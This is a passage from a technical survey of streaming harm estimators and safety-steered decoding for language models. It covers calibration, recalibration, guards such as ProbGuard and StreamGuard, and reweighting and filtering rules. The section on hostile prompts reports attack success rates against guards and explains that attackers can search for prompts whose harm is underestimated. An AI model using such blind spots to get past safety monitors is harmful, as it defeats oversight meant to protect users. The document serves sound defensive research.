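The exact test requires an estimate for every possible next token, though a developer can leave out the unlikely ones. If those have a total probability of 0.01, omitting them changes the average by at most 0.01. A developer can use less compute by sampling many responses from the base model and averaging their estimates at tokens 10, 50, 200 and so on, keeping the last estimate for any response that has finished. The average should stay flat, because the true harm value doesn't rise or fall on average as the base model generates a response.

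Failing this test is more informative than passing it. An estimator that gives 0.5 to every prefix passes. An estimator that has perfectly learned to predict the labels of a judge with constant error rates also passes, because f + (1 − f − m) · h(s) has the same averaging property as h(s). The developer still needs labels for some finished responses to check the estimates against real outcomes.

### Good ranking and poor calibration in a trained estimator

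Einbinder and colleagues report both kinds of measure for the small network they trained on Mistral-7B's hidden states. The table gives their results for each quarter of the response. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the network flags at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Dataset | Measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | ROC-AUC | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.962 |
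| | ECE | 0.127 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.135 |
| | Recall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | ROC-AUC | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| | ECE | 0.182 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| | Recall | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BeaverTails | ROC-AUC | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| | ECE | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.198 | 0.178 |
| | Recall | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The researchers don't say which class recall refers to, but it must be the harmful one, because accuracy, precision and recall together imply that the positive class makes up 12.7, 19.5 and 11.5 per cent of the three test sets. The BeaverTails figures fit a test set of 1,000 responses, 115 of them harmful. The network would then have caught 61 of the harmful responses in the first quarter and 82 in the second.

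The network ranks responses well from the first quarter onwards, but its calibration is poor throughout. On BeaverTails, the share of harmful responses is 0.115 and the ECE is larger than that, so an estimator that gave every response 0.115 would be better calibrated. Underestimates can add at most 0.115 to the ECE, because only that share of responses is harmful, so the rest must come from overestimates.

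The training loss could explain these high estimates, although this is an inference from its formula, not a reported result. The class weights of 0.7 and 0.3 multiply the odds of harm by 7/3, which turns a true risk of 0.05 into an estimate of 0.11. The focal term raises that estimate to 0.24. Together, the two effects turn 0.008 into 0.10 and 0.035 into 0.20. Most prefixes probably have a true risk of a few per cent, because so few responses are harmful. If so, errors of this size would produce an ECE close to the reported one.

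The loss doesn't explain the low recall. It turns a harm value of 0.30 into an estimate of 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.5 should flag more prefixes than it would with calibrated estimates. Some misses are unavoidable early on, since a response that ends in harm may start with a prefix that has a low harm value. This is a weaker explanation for the last quarter, where most of the text is visible and recall on BeaverTails is still 0.59. The smoothness penalty may also hold down sudden rises in the estimates, averaging over a quarter dilutes a short harmful passage, and some of the judge's "harmful" labels are wrong. Retraining the network with ordinary log loss, with and without the penalty, would help separate these causes.

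### Training on measured frequencies

Huang and colleagues trained their estimator, ProbGuard, to predict the share of harmful endings among the 16 continuations, using log loss without class weights or the focal term. They compared it with 13 existing methods on the first ten tokens of responses from three base models. Most of the 13 were guards, which are classifiers that flag unsafe prompts or responses. The table shows the ECE of four methods in three of the nine combinations of base model and prompt set.

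| Method | Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama3-8B, S-Eval | Gemma2-9B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.420 | 0.257 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.098 | 0.318 | 0.009 |
| ShieldHead | 0.539 | 0.094 | 0.242 |
| ProbGuard | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.007 |

The comparison favours ProbGuard because its training and test prompts came from the same three sources, though without overlap, and the same procedure produced the targets for both. Most of the other methods also had a different task. For instance, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives, so its verdict can be correct for the text so far but a poor forecast of the text to come.

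Even so, Qwen3Guard-Stream's ECE ranges from 0.009 to 0.318 within its row, where only the base model and the prompts change. The low figure is probably due to Gemma2 seldom writing anything harmful in response to these prompts, in which case a guard that rarely fires looks well calibrated. A developer can therefore learn little from a published ECE about the guard's calibration on a different base model.

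Huang and colleagues claim that ProbGuard has the best calibration in all nine combinations, but ShieldHead has a slightly lower ECE for Llama3 on S-Eval. ShieldHead's Brier score there is almost twice as high as ProbGuard's (0.134 against 0.069), so its individual estimates are much worse, although its group averages are no worse.

The training target seems to matter more than the input. At each step, ProbGuard reads the base model's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens, instead of just the sampled token. A version trained on the sampled tokens alone had a slightly higher Brier score for Qwen3-8B (0.0159, up from 0.0141) but a lower ECE (0.018, down from 0.025). The best existing method had a Brier score of 0.115. Judging by the comparison of 16 continuations with 128, sampling noise in the measured harm values accounts for roughly 0.006 of ProbGuard's 0.0141.

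Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, also trained on repeated continuations, but used four different models to write them. On 813 harmful responses, their 8-billion-parameter estimator, StreamGuard, flagged 92.6 per cent by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5 per cent late and missed 4.9 per cent. A Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size flagged 89.9 per cent on time and missed 7.9 per cent. These figures measure decisions at a cut-off, so they don't show whether the estimated probabilities are calibrated. They also provide little evidence about harm that develops slowly, because the first harmful sentence was the first sentence of the response in 91 per cent of cases.

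StreamGuard's results depended on which model wrote the continuations. With continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, it caught 93.8 per cent of the harmful responses on time and flagged 5.2 per cent of safe responses that resemble unsafe ones. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9 and 4.4 per cent. An estimator trained on continuations from several models predicts an average of their harm values, which may not match any one of them. A developer who wants probabilities for a particular base model should generate the continuations with that model, or at least recalibrate the estimator on that model's responses.

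Kavumba and colleagues argue that copying the final label to every prefix trains an estimator to rate openings such as "I" or "The" as dangerous. This is a problem when harmful responses are over-represented in the dataset, but not when responses are sampled from the base model, as the argument for CD-FUDGE shows. Repeated continuation still gives much less noise per prefix, but it requires much more computation.

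### Recalibration

If an estimator ranks responses well, a developer can often correct its estimates without retraining it. The developer uses held-out responses to fit a simple function that maps each old estimate to a new one. The common methods use either the log-odds of the estimate, z = ln(ĥ / (1 − ĥ)), or its rank.

Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T and converts the result back into a probability. Values of T above 1 move every estimate towards 0.5, and values below 1 move estimates away from it. An estimate of exactly 0.5 stays the same, so temperature scaling can't correct the error from the focal loss, which produces an estimate of 0.50 when the harm value is 0.30.

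Platt scaling adds a shift:

new estimate = σ(a · z + b)

The developer chooses a and b by logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For the focal loss of Einbinder and colleagues, a = 1.8 and b = −0.85 undo almost all of the distortion, turning the estimates for tokens C, B, A and D from 0.24, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.85 back into 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.91. If the loss is the main cause of the high ECE, fitting a and b should remove most of that error.

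Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old estimate should never get a lower new one. It sorts the prefixes by estimate and merges neighbouring groups whose harm rates are in the wrong order, until the rates rise with the estimates. It can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. It also gives ranges of estimates the same new value, which creates ties between candidates.

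The held-out responses should come from the unsteered base model. Prefixes of one response share a label, so the developer should put all of them in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise the test results will look better than they should.

Errors can differ between the start and end of a response, which is a reason to correct estimates separately by position. The correction has to use the number of tokens written so far, because the response's final length, and therefore the current quarter, is unknown during generation. Separate curves also make the estimate jump when the correction switches from one curve to the next, which violates the averaging property. Adding position as another input to the logistic regression avoids these jumps. In Einbinder and colleagues' results, the ECE on each dataset varies by only 0.013 to 0.041 between quarters, so a single correction for the whole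 response is a sensible start.

None of these methods can distinguish between prefixes that have the same estimate and the same position. Suppose medical questions and requests for weapons both get an estimate of 0.10, but their true harm values are 0.02 and 0.18, respectively. Correcting this error requires better training of the estimator or a separate correction for each topic.

### Which uses need calibrated probabilities

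Choosing the least harmful of several candidates requires only that the estimates rank them correctly. A cut-off also requires only a correct ranking if the developer sets it by trying values on held-out responses, so Einbinder and colleagues could use a network with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2.

A harm ceiling that people read as "at most a 10 per cent chance of harm" requires estimates that are accurate around 0.10. A budget that adds up risk over a response, or over many conversations, requires accuracy across the system's whole operating range. Comparing estimators for different kinds of harm also requires this, because 0.10 from one must mean the same as 0.10 from another. The overall ECE can be misleading for these uses because nearly all prefixes may have estimates below 0.05, and their small errors can keep the average low even when the error near the ceiling is large.

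Even where ranking is enough, the usual ROC-AUC may measure the wrong ranking, because it compares responses to different prompts and an estimator can do well by recognising dangerous prompts. A system that chooses the next token needs to rank continuations of the *same* prefix. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) tested their own streaming guard, which scores a response as it is generated, on pairs of safe and harmful responses to the same prompt. It classified both responses correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs. A guard that ignored the response would get no pairs right, so this one depended heavily on the prompt.

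The researchers traced the problem to their training data, in which 97.8 per cent of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so a guard could learn to recognise nearly all of them from the prompt alone. They made a second training set of 106,043 responses designed around the guard's mistakes, in which about half of the harmful responses began safely. They trained the guard further on this set, then averaged the weights of the old and new guards. In their own tests, the combined guard produced 38 per cent fewer false alarms on six benchmarks.

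Relying on the prompt is reasonable before the response begins, when the harm value depends on nothing else, but it becomes an error once the response has taken a direction. The high first-quarter ROC-AUC that Einbinder and colleagues report could partly reflect differences between prompts. A developer could check this by sampling many responses to each test prompt, computing ROC-AUC within each prompt, and averaging the results.

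### Rare harms and long responses

When harm is very rare, an estimator can get a good calibration score without distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, an estimator that always gives 0 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0001. At that rate, a developer would have to sample about a million responses to see 100 harmful ones. A developer who finds no harm in 3,000 responses can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

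Developers can instead collect harmful responses deliberately, but then they have to correct the estimates for the extra harmful examples. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and half of the training set is harmful. The odds of harm in training are about 10,000 times too high, so the developer has to subtract about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, from each estimated log-odds. This correction is exact only if the harmful examples are a random sample of the harmful responses the base model would write, and responses collected by hand or from another model rarely are.

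There is little evidence on whether the estimates are calibrated for long responses. Huang and colleagues tested prefixes of at most 20 tokens, and ProbGuard's ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.014 over that range. They cut off continuations after 512 tokens, so a continuation that became harmful only later counted as safe. In Einbinder and colleagues' HH-RLHF test, the longest responses had about 2,000 characters, or a few hundred words. Calibration showed no clear trend with length. ROC-AUC was 0.985 for the shortest quarter of the responses and between 0.906 and 0.918 for the others, though the confidence intervals overlap.

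False alarms are also more likely in a long response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if a streaming guard fires at any token, which is how such guards work in practice. If each token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, 18 per cent of safe 2,000-token responses would trigger one. Real errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still grow with length.

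*SentGuard* (2026) similarly argues that token-level scores are unstable and often cause false alarms, especially in outputs with long reasoning, and proposes scoring whole sentences instead. Kavumba and colleagues require two consecutive alarms to count a response as harmful. Lenin and colleagues stop generation after two consecutive token scores of at least 0.70. They also stop after a single score of at least 0.975, because a harmful answer may be very short. Such rules reduce isolated false alarms but delay the response to harmful output.

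### New topics, other languages and hostile prompts

A reliability curve shows calibration only for the prompts used to draw it. Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three prompt sets. Its ECE for Qwen3-8B was 0.025 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.054 on S-Eval, even though its training included prompts from both sources. On a new topic, the error could be larger, and the estimates could be too high or too low. Developers should therefore draw a separate curve for each topic and language that matters to them, because in a combined curve, overestimates in one can cancel out underestimates in another.

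Languages also require their own training data. To cover 17 languages, Lenin and colleagues trained a separate version of their guard on about 1.06 million labelled conversations in those languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.1, against 75.8 for the best competing streaming guard. F1 measures decisions at a single cut-off, so it does not show that an estimate of 0.10 corresponds to the same rate of harm in each language.

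Hostile prompts are a harder problem because attackers choose prompts that work. *FreoStream* (2026) lists two main limitations of streaming guards: they protect less well against such prompts, and they block sensitive but harmless text. Huang and colleagues tested six published attack methods on Qwen3-8B with two sets of harmful requests. Without protection, the attacks succeeded in 54 and 38 per cent of cases. When ProbGuard could stop the response based on its first ten tokens, they succeeded in less than 1 per cent. With Qwen3Guard-Stream, they succeeded in 17 per cent of cases on one set and 2 per cent on the other.

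These results are encouraging, but the attacks were designed to make a language model comply, not to mislead a harm estimator. An attacker who can try many prompts against the whole system will keep the ones for which the estimate is too low. Calibration doesn't protect against this, because it is an average over prompts that the attacker didn't choose. Steering has a milder form of the same problem, because it also favours outputs whose harm is underestimated. Attack success rates also don't show how many harmless responses the same cut-off would stop.

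A developer can look for such failures by keeping a separate set of hostile prompts and adding new ones as people find them. When a response turns out harmful despite a low estimate, the developer can measure the harm values by repeated continuation. Checks during normal use should include randomly chosen prefixes as well as those with high estimates, because a developer who sends the judge only responses flagged by the estimator will find false alarms but no missed harms.

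## Reweighting tokens by predicted harm

Reweighting changes the probabilities of tokens according to their harm estimates, without forbidding any token. The system lowers the probabilities of tokens with high estimates, raises the others so that the total is still one, and draws the next token from the result. The main design choice is the formula that turns an estimate into a change of probability. Formulas differ greatly in how they treat a token like A, which is common and moderately risky.

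### Early methods

Reweighting grew out of work on controlling the topic or style of text. PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues, 2019) applies a small classifier to the base model's hidden states and uses gradient ascent to shift those states towards text with the desired attribute. GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2020) scores a prefix by combining two models, one for wanted text and one for unwanted text. DExperts (Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a small "expert" model to make desirable tokens more likely and a small "anti-expert" to make undesirable ones less likely.

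PPLM's classifier scores the text only up to the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained theirs to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, which is the same kind of forecast as a harm estimate. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete a Shakespeare couplet with a line that kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded for 44 per cent of 154 couplets, a fine-tuned GPT-2 for 21 per cent and PPLM for none. However, FUDGE's output scored 0.44 on an automatic measure of grammar, compared with 0.52 for the unsteered model.

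For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, then multiplied their probabilities. Multiplying is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. A developer who multiplies estimates for several kinds of harm may count one risk twice. If two kinds of harm each have a probability of 0.40 and always occur together, the probability of avoiding both is 0.60, but multiplying 0.60 by 0.60 gives 0.36.

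### Conditioning on a safe ending

FUDGE's formula follows from Bayes' rule. Write v(s, a) for the safety value after token a, which is 1 − h(s, a). The probability that the base model chooses a, given that the finished response turns out safe, is

P(a | s, safe) = π(a | s) · v(s, a) / v(s)

The denominator is the same for every token, so the system only has to multiply each token's probability by its safety value and rescale the results to sum to one.

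Multiplied over a whole response, these factors cancel, because the numerator at one token is the denominator at the next. The probability of a safe response is therefore its base-model probability divided by the safety value of the prompt. With exact values, the system would never write a harmful response, because the last factor would be zero, and it would keep the relative frequencies of the safe ones. Generating complete responses and discarding the harmful ones gives the same distribution, but the Bayes rule needs only one pass. From the example prefix, the total divergence from the base model would be −ln 0.7175, or 0.33 nats, which is the minimum for any distribution with no harmful responses.

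This result depends on steering every token. At the example prefix, the Bayes rule lowers the probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.418. If the base model then finished the response without further steering, the probability of harm would be 0.221, down from 0.2825. Most of the reduction in harm must therefore come from steering later tokens, which requires the estimator to recognise the harmful continuations of A in time.

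Yang and Klein say FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because the classifier is only approximate and the system considers only the 200 most likely tokens. A developer can strengthen the steering by raising the safety values to a power above 1. Yang and Klein chose not to adjust the strength, because the result would no longer be the base model conditioned on the attribute.

### Trading harm against divergence

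Mudgal and colleagues start from a trade-off instead. Controlled Decoding, their method, chooses the next-token distribution q that maximises

λ · [Σₐ q(a) · v(s, a) − v(s)] − KL(q ‖ π)

The bracket is the expected gain in safety if the system steers this one token and the base model writes the rest. The strength λ sets how much divergence the system allows for that gain.

To solve this, let Z be the sum over all tokens of π(a | s) · e^(λ·v(s, a)), and let q* be the distribution that gives each token its share of Z. Substituting these into the objective turns it into

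−KL(q ‖ q*) + ln Z − λ · v(s)

Only the first term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the unique best choice is q = q*. In terms of harm,

steered probability of a ∝ π(a | s) · e^(−λ·h(s, a))

At the optimum, a small further reduction in expected harm increases the KL divergence from the original distribution by λ nats per unit of harm, where λ is the strength. At strength 5, reducing expected harm by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.05 nats.

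The table compares the rules on the four example tokens. Expected harm means the true probability of harm if steering stops after this token. In the last column, the estimator wrongly puts A's harm at 0.28 instead of 0.40.

| Token | Harm value | Base model | Bayes rule | Exponential rule, strength 5 | Same, with the error in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.184 | 0.292 |
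| B | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.376 | 0.496 | 0.431 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.199 | 0.318 | 0.276 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm | | 0.2825 | 0.221 | 0.141 | 0.175 |
| Divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Both rules nearly eliminate D. They differ mainly in their effect on A, which the exponential rule cuts by almost two thirds. At this token, the exponential rule halves the expected harm but produces about six times the divergence of the Bayes rule.

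Einbinder and colleagues derive a version that varies the strength by prefix, using the smallest strength that brings the average safety value of the next token up to a minimum, c. If the base model already meets the minimum, the strength is zero. With c at 0.85, the example prefix needs a strength of about 4.5. They prove that if the steered distribution meets the minimum at every prefix, the whole response is safe with probability at least c. The proof assumes the safety values are exact, and no strength can meet the minimum at a prefix where every token's safety value is below c.

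### The best token and the best response

The exponential rule is optimal for a single steered token, but the system goes on to steer the rest of the response too. The best policy for whole responses comes from applying the same objective to them: λ times the probability of a safe response, minus the divergence of the entire response. The same derivation gives

probability of response y ∝ π(y) · e^(λ·r(y))

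where r(y) is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is harmful. Einbinder and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this directly, because the normalising sum runs over every possible response. Its next-token probabilities have a simple form, however. Adding up all the responses that begin with prefix s and token a gives

steered probability of a ∝ π(a | s) · E[e^(λ·r) | s, a]

The exponential rule takes the average of r first and then the exponential. The optimum for whole responses takes the exponential first and then the average, so it needs a different value function, (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λ·r) | s, a], in place of the safety value. For binary labels, this simplifies to

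steered probability of a ∝ π(a | s) · [1 − (1 − e^(−λ)) · h(s, a)]

As λ grows, e^(−λ) shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches the Bayes rule. It is already close at λ = 5, where it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.419, 0.376, 0.198 and 0.007.

The whole-response optimum reduces A less because it accounts for steering at later tokens. Suppose that one more token decides whether the response is harmful, and that after A, 40 per cent of the base model's choices are harmful and the rest are safe. Applying the exponential rule at strength 5 to both tokens reduces the probability of harm to 0.14 per cent, with a KL divergence of 0.46 nats from the base model. The best whole-response policy reaches the same probability with a divergence of 0.32 nats. The exponential rule's extra divergence comes mostly from avoiding A, although steering the second token would have removed nearly all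 of A's harm.

The exponential rule still has an advantage because it reduces the risk of harm earlier. If the estimator fails after the first token, the probability of harm is 0.141 with this rule, instead of about 0.22. A developer who distrusts the later estimates might reasonably accept the extra divergence.

### Value Augmented Sampling and ARGS

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues independently reached the exponential rule in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024). They present it as the way to maximise the expected reward of the finished response while limiting divergence from the base model. If that limit applies to the whole response, their claim conflicts with the derivation above, because the ordinary value function solves only the one-token problem. Mudgal and colleagues also describe their token-by-token objective as more restrictive than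 the whole-response objective.

To save computation, Han and colleagues score only the k tokens that the base model rates most likely. With β as the strength, the steered probability of a is proportional to

π(a | s) · e^(β·V(s, a)) for the k scored tokens

π(a | s) · e^(β·V̄(s)) for all others

where V is the estimated value and V̄ is its average over the scored tokens. In other words, each unscored token gets an average score. This seems harmless for style but is risky for safety. With k = 2 and β = 5 in the example, the system scores A and B and treats D as if its harm were 0.25. D keeps a probability of 0.047, almost its original 0.05, and contributes about a fifth of the remaining harm. Dropping the unscored tokens would avoid this, but it would also remove C, the safest token.

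The published results concern quality more than harm. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote summaries, GPT-4 rated those produced with Value Augmented Sampling above those produced with FUDGE about 60 per cent of the time. Value Augmented Sampling performed about as well as choosing the best of 128 complete summaries, which took at least six times as much computation.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add the reward instead of using it as an exponent. Each of the k most likely tokens gets the score

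LM(a | s) + w · r(s, a)

where LM is the base model's output for the token, r is the reward model's score for the extended prefix, and w is a weight. The greedy version takes the token with the highest score. The other version samples in proportion to the exponential of the score divided by a temperature.

Later papers define LM differently. Einbinder and colleagues use the token's probability, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which includes ARGS as a baseline, uses the raw logits, the unnormalised scores behind the probabilities. With safety values as the reward and w = 1, adding the reward to probabilities gives A a score of 1.10 and B a score of 1.20, so the greedy version picks B. Adding it to logits makes the greedy version pick A. Because the output can change, a developer needs to check which version a published weight belongs to before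 using it. If the system uses logits and samples at a temperature of 1, ARGS is the exponential rule with strength w, restricted to the k candidates.

On the Anthropic dialogues, with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over always choosing the most likely token. The same reward model steered the text and scored it, so part of this gain may come from exploiting that model's errors. In a more independent evaluation by GPT-4, the ARGS response won or tied in 64.33 per cent of comparisons. Raising the weight on the reward increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Large weights also made responses less coherent with their prompts.

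### How much a wrong estimate can change

The last column of the earlier table shows the effect of one error. The estimator underestimates A's harm by 0.12, which raises A's probability from 0.184 to 0.292 and the true expected harm from 0.141 to 0.175. The expected harm calculated from the system's own estimates would still be 0.14, so it would not reveal the mistake.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on such effects for the exponential rule. If no estimate is wrong by more than η, the total probability of any set of tokens can change by at most

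tanh(λη / 2)

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the estimator underestimates the harm of every token in some set by η and overestimates the harm of every other token by η. These errors multiply the odds of choosing a token from the set by e^(2λη). The probability of choosing from the set changes most when the odds go from e^(−λη) to e^(λη), which raises that probability by tanh(λη / 2).

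| Strength | Error up to 0.05 | Error up to 0.10 | Error up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Errors of up to 0.20 in the harm estimates could shift three quarters of the probability from one set of tokens to another at strength 10. The same errors hardly matter at strength 0.2, because the system makes little use of the estimates.

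The bound applies to one token and limits how far probability can move, but it does not limit the harm. With an error of 0.12 and a steering strength of 5, the bound is 0.29, but the error in A alone moves only 0.11 of the probability. If the estimator also underestimated the harm of D by 0.12 and overestimated the harm of B and C by 0.12 each, the expected harm would rise to 0.220, undoing more than half of the benefit of steering.

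Under the exponential rule, errors that are equal for every token cancel when the system rescales the probabilities, so the rule can tolerate some poor calibration. At strength 5, for example, the focal-loss estimates from the earlier sections give an expected harm of 0.154, not much worse than 0.141. The Bayes rule instead depends on ratios of safety values, so an estimator that never gives a harm above 0.95 would leave even a certainly harmful token with some probability.

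Independent random errors in the harm estimates don't average out, because steering favours tokens whose harm is underestimated. If there are many candidates and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the estimate for the chosen token is too low by λσ² on average, where λ is the steering strength. With σ at 0.05, that is about 0.01 when λ is 5 and 0.05 when λ is 20.

### Which tokens to score

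If the estimator scores one candidate per call, the computation for each generated token is roughly m + kn, in the notation of Han and colleagues, where m is the computation for the base model, n is the computation for one estimator call and k is the number of candidates. If an estimator call takes 1 per cent as much computation as the base model, scoring 20 candidates adds 20 per cent. Scoring a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take the total to 321 times that of the base model alone. Estimators that score the whole vocabulary in one call avoid this problem.

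Khanov and colleagues scored only the 10 most likely tokens and found that scoring 40 made little difference to the average reward. Einbinder and colleagues drew 40 candidates at random from the base model in their version of Controlled Decoding. This version generated text about as fast as the other steering methods they tested.

An average reward can hide the cases that matter most for safety. Once a response has begun to comply with a dangerous request, the tokens that would turn it into a refusal may be very unlikely under the base model, and reweighting can't choose them if they aren't among the candidates. Even when the whole vocabulary is scored, the exponential rule can multiply the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most e^λ, which is 148 at strength λ = 5. If a safe refusal has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and every alternative is certain to end in harm, the rule at that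 strength would raise the refusal's probability to only about 1.5 per cent. The Bayes rule with exact values would choose the refusal every time, with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base model.

Both rules also leave the probabilities unchanged when all the candidates have the same harm value, even if that value is 0.90.

### Changes to responses that were already safe

With exact values, the Bayes rule preserves the mix of safe responses, but the exponential rule changes it. From the example prefix, 42 per cent of the base model's safe responses go through A. After one token of steering at strength 5, the share falls to 13 per cent. The system writes fewer of these safe responses because they share an opening with harmful ones.

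Even if steering altered only 1 per cent of token choices, 95 per cent of 300-token responses would contain at least one change. Einbinder and colleagues found that Controlled Decoding, ARGS and another reweighting method changed every response in their tests. Their own filter, at its mildest setting, left 81 to 85 per cent of responses unchanged.

Counting changed responses exaggerates the difference in quality, because one altered word counts as much as a new answer. The count also depends on how the program draws random numbers. For example, a system that draws 40 candidates and chooses among them can produce different text from the base model even when the reweighting strength is zero.

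Einbinder and colleagues also report that, on the Anthropic dialogues, the reweighting methods reduced safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original text when the base model's response had been safe. Some of the loss in safety and similarity would occur without steering, because a second response to the same prompt may be harmful even if the first was safe, and it will differ from the first anyway. Comparing the steered responses with a second unsteered sample for each prompt would show how much of the loss comes from the steering.

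### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Mudgal and colleagues tested token-by-token Controlled Decoding on the small PaLM 2-XXS model. When the reward was response length, it gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than methods that retrain the model. For helpful and harmless dialogue, it improved little on those methods, but choosing between longer blocks of text helped substantially.

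One possible explanation is that a single token seldom changes the expected quality of a response by more than the estimator's error. The estimators in this experiment matched human judgments on only about 63 per cent of pairs of finished responses. The test also provides little evidence about harm specifically, because the judging model's instructions listed helpfulness, politeness, honesty and similar qualities, but not harmlessness.

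In 2026, Einbinder and colleagues measured harm directly on newer but still small open models, namely Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They compared their filter with Controlled Decoding at strengths from 0.2 to 10, using the same estimator for both. The filter stayed closer to the base model's text. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to that of the reweighting methods or better, though it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The judge had to count a safe alternative to a criminal request as unhelpful, so some of the measured loss of helpfulness comes from responses that a safety system should give.

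In a separate test, they added random noise to the estimates, with a standard deviation up to twice the estimates' variation within a response. The table shows the share of harmless responses.

| Dataset | Base model | Controlled Decoding, no added noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise | Filter, no added noise | Filter, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.945 |
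| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 0.875 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.870 | 0.925 | 0.895 |

The filter did better than Controlled Decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, and the researchers take this as evidence that it is more robust. But they ran Controlled Decoding at a strength of only 0.2, which they chose to match an estimated safety threshold in the two methods. At that strength, the bound implies that noise can do little damage, and on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, Controlled Decoding's gain over the base model was within about two standard errors even without noise. The comparison shows that weak reweighting gives little protection, but testing its robustness would require a strength at which Controlled Decoding is as safe as the filter without noise.

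## Rejecting tokens whose predicted harm is too high

Filtering forbids every next token whose estimated harm exceeds a set ceiling. It is the text counterpart of a safety critic's veto. Einbinder and colleagues introduced the rule to language models in May 2026 and called it value-filtered decoding. Under filtering, a small change in a token's harm estimate usually has no effect, but it removes or restores the token if the estimate crosses the ceiling, whereas reweighting would change the token's probability only slightly.

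### Where the ceiling falls

The table shows the effect of different ceilings on the four example tokens, using their true harm values. Expected harm is again calculated for the case where the base model writes the rest of the response without steering. The last column gives the share of the base model's safe responses that the filter changes because they pass through a forbidden token.

| Harm ceiling | Tokens left | Expected harm | Divergence (nats) | Safe responses changed |
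|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | A, B, C, D | 0.2825 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.40 to 0.89 | A, B, C | 0.250 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 to 0.39 | B, C | 0.083 | 0.80 | 42.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.09 | C | 0.050 | 1.90 | 80.1% |

A ceiling of 0.30 leaves B with a probability of two thirds and C with one third. Lowering the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.45 has no effect, but lowering it from 0.41 to 0.39 removes A, which cuts expected harm by two thirds and changes about sixty times as many safe responses.

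Removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that obeys the ceiling. Let Z be the base model's total probability for the allowed tokens, which is 0.45 when only B and C remain. The filtered distribution f gives each allowed token a probability of π(a | s)/Z. Any other distribution q that obeys the ceiling also uses only allowed tokens, and for each of them ln(q/π) equals ln(q/f) + ln(1/Z). Averaging over q gives

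KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ f) + ln(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals f. The minimum is therefore ln(1/0.45), or 0.80 nats. Always choosing B would also satisfy the ceiling, but the result would be 1.20 nats because this also excludes C.

This makes the filter optimal for a limit on each token's predicted harm. For a limit on the *average* harm of the next token, the exponential rule from the previous section changes the base model's distribution less. At strength 12, it brings expected harm to 0.084 with a divergence of 0.73 nats from the base model, by leaving A a 2 per cent chance and making C almost as likely as B. The filter keeps B twice as likely as C, as in the base model, and never generates a prefix whose predicted harm is above the ceiling. If the assumptions of the safety proof described earlier hold, the response's probability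 of harm therefore stays at or below the ceiling.

### Sampling from the filtered distribution

To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, Einbinder and colleagues use rejection sampling. At each position in the response, their program works as follows:

1. Draw one token from the base model's probabilities and estimate the harm of the prefix with that token added.
2. If the estimate is at or below the ceiling, keep the token.
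3. If not, draw 39 more tokens and keep the first one that passes.
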